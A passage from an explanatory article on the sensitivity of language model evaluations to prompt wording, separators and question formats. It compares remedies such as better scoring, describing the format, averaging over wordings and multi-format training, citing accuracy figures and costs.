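If the shop had tested only one wording, it would have chosen A for three of the five wordings and B for the other two. By the program's scores, B has a slightly higher mean across all five and no bad result. But someone reading A's replies to wording 4 finds that the program marked 26 correct refusals wrong, all beginning with "Unfortunately". Counting them as correct raises A's score on that wording from 142 to 168 out of 200, or 84%, and its mean to 84.4%. If B's replies contain no such cases, A is now ahead by 1.8 points.

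The scores of both models now vary little across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, or a variance of 1.3. If repeated runs of wording 1 have a standard deviation of 1 point, chance accounts for 1.0 of that variance. The wording then accounts for the remaining 0.3, which is a standard deviation of about half a point.

A's lead isn't secure either. Each model has given 1,000 answers, but to only 200 different messages, and testing more wordings wouldn't add messages. If the models disagree on a fifth of the messages, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, which is larger than the lead. The shop would need more messages to find out which model is better, or it could take the cheaper one.

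### Comparing the remedies

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) divides remedies into those that leave the model's weights unchanged and those that update them through training. Most developers can use only the first kind.

The easiest remedy is to describe the format in the prompt. Su and colleagues added a line that named the separator, which raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 28 points across all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The spread in scores didn't always shrink, although they call the result a gain in robustness. On CommonsenseQA, the spread fell from 40 to 18 points for the large Llama model but rose from 29 to 46 for the small one.

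Averaging over five wordings takes five times as many calls. For models used as judges, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier that predicts when the first verdict is enough, and they estimate that this reduces the number of calls to two per answer. The classifier recognizes 69% of stable verdicts, but their calculation assumes that 69% of all answers need only one call. On rating scales, where they count only 44% of first verdicts as stable, the same formula gives about three calls per answer.

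Training can make a model less dependent on the type of question. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into matching true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three paraphrases of each. A model solved a format if it got at least two of the three paraphrases right. These are the results for GLM4-9B on questions it hadn't trained on:

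| Training | Amount of training data | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 1.9 | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| Four formats for the 30% least consistent questions | 1.9 | 90.2% | 17.8% |
| Four formats for all questions | 4.0 | 92.2% | 19.6% |

(The second column is relative to one set of multiple-choice questions.) The comparison with the same amount of multiple-choice training shows that the variety of formats accounts for the difference. The gap between the last two columns exaggerates the inconsistency, because many questions "solved in at least one format" are probably lucky guesses. A model that guesses on three true-or-false statements gets at least two right half the time. The untrained GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats, more than the smaller model did after any of the training.

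This training covered types of question, and it may not help with separators or reworded instructions. Su and colleagues trained a small Llama model on randomly chosen separators and saw no consistent benefit. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the same model's MMLU scores varied by only about 1 point across all 30 separators, which left almost nothing to improve.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
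| Better scoring | Standard deviation down from 28 points to 0.5 in one case | Some reading, or one judge call per answer |
| Describing the format | Higher average accuracy, but not always a smaller spread | One line of text |
| Averaging over five wordings | Judges' correlation with people up by 0.05 to 0.12 | Five times the calls |
| Training on several formats | Questions solved in all four formats up from 12.1% to 19.6% | Access to the weights and up to four times the training data |
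| Re-testing after every change | Best separator differs between models and between prompts | 1,000 answers for 200 items and five wordings |

Better scoring comes first because the other remedies can't be judged without it. Averaging is worthwhile when a comparison is close or an error would have serious consequences, but it is rarely worthwhile for a live assistant that has to answer each customer once.

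Re-testing after a change catches problems the change has introduced, though it doesn't make the model more stable. In Su and colleagues' MMLU tests, the line break was the best separator for Llama-3.1-8B. A team that kept it after switching to Qwen2.5-7B would have scored 52%, compared with 65% for an exclamation mark. A small change to the prompt can also alter how separators compare. With Qwen, the ">" sign scored 11 points below the exclamation mark until the researchers added the line that named the separator, after which the two were nearly level.
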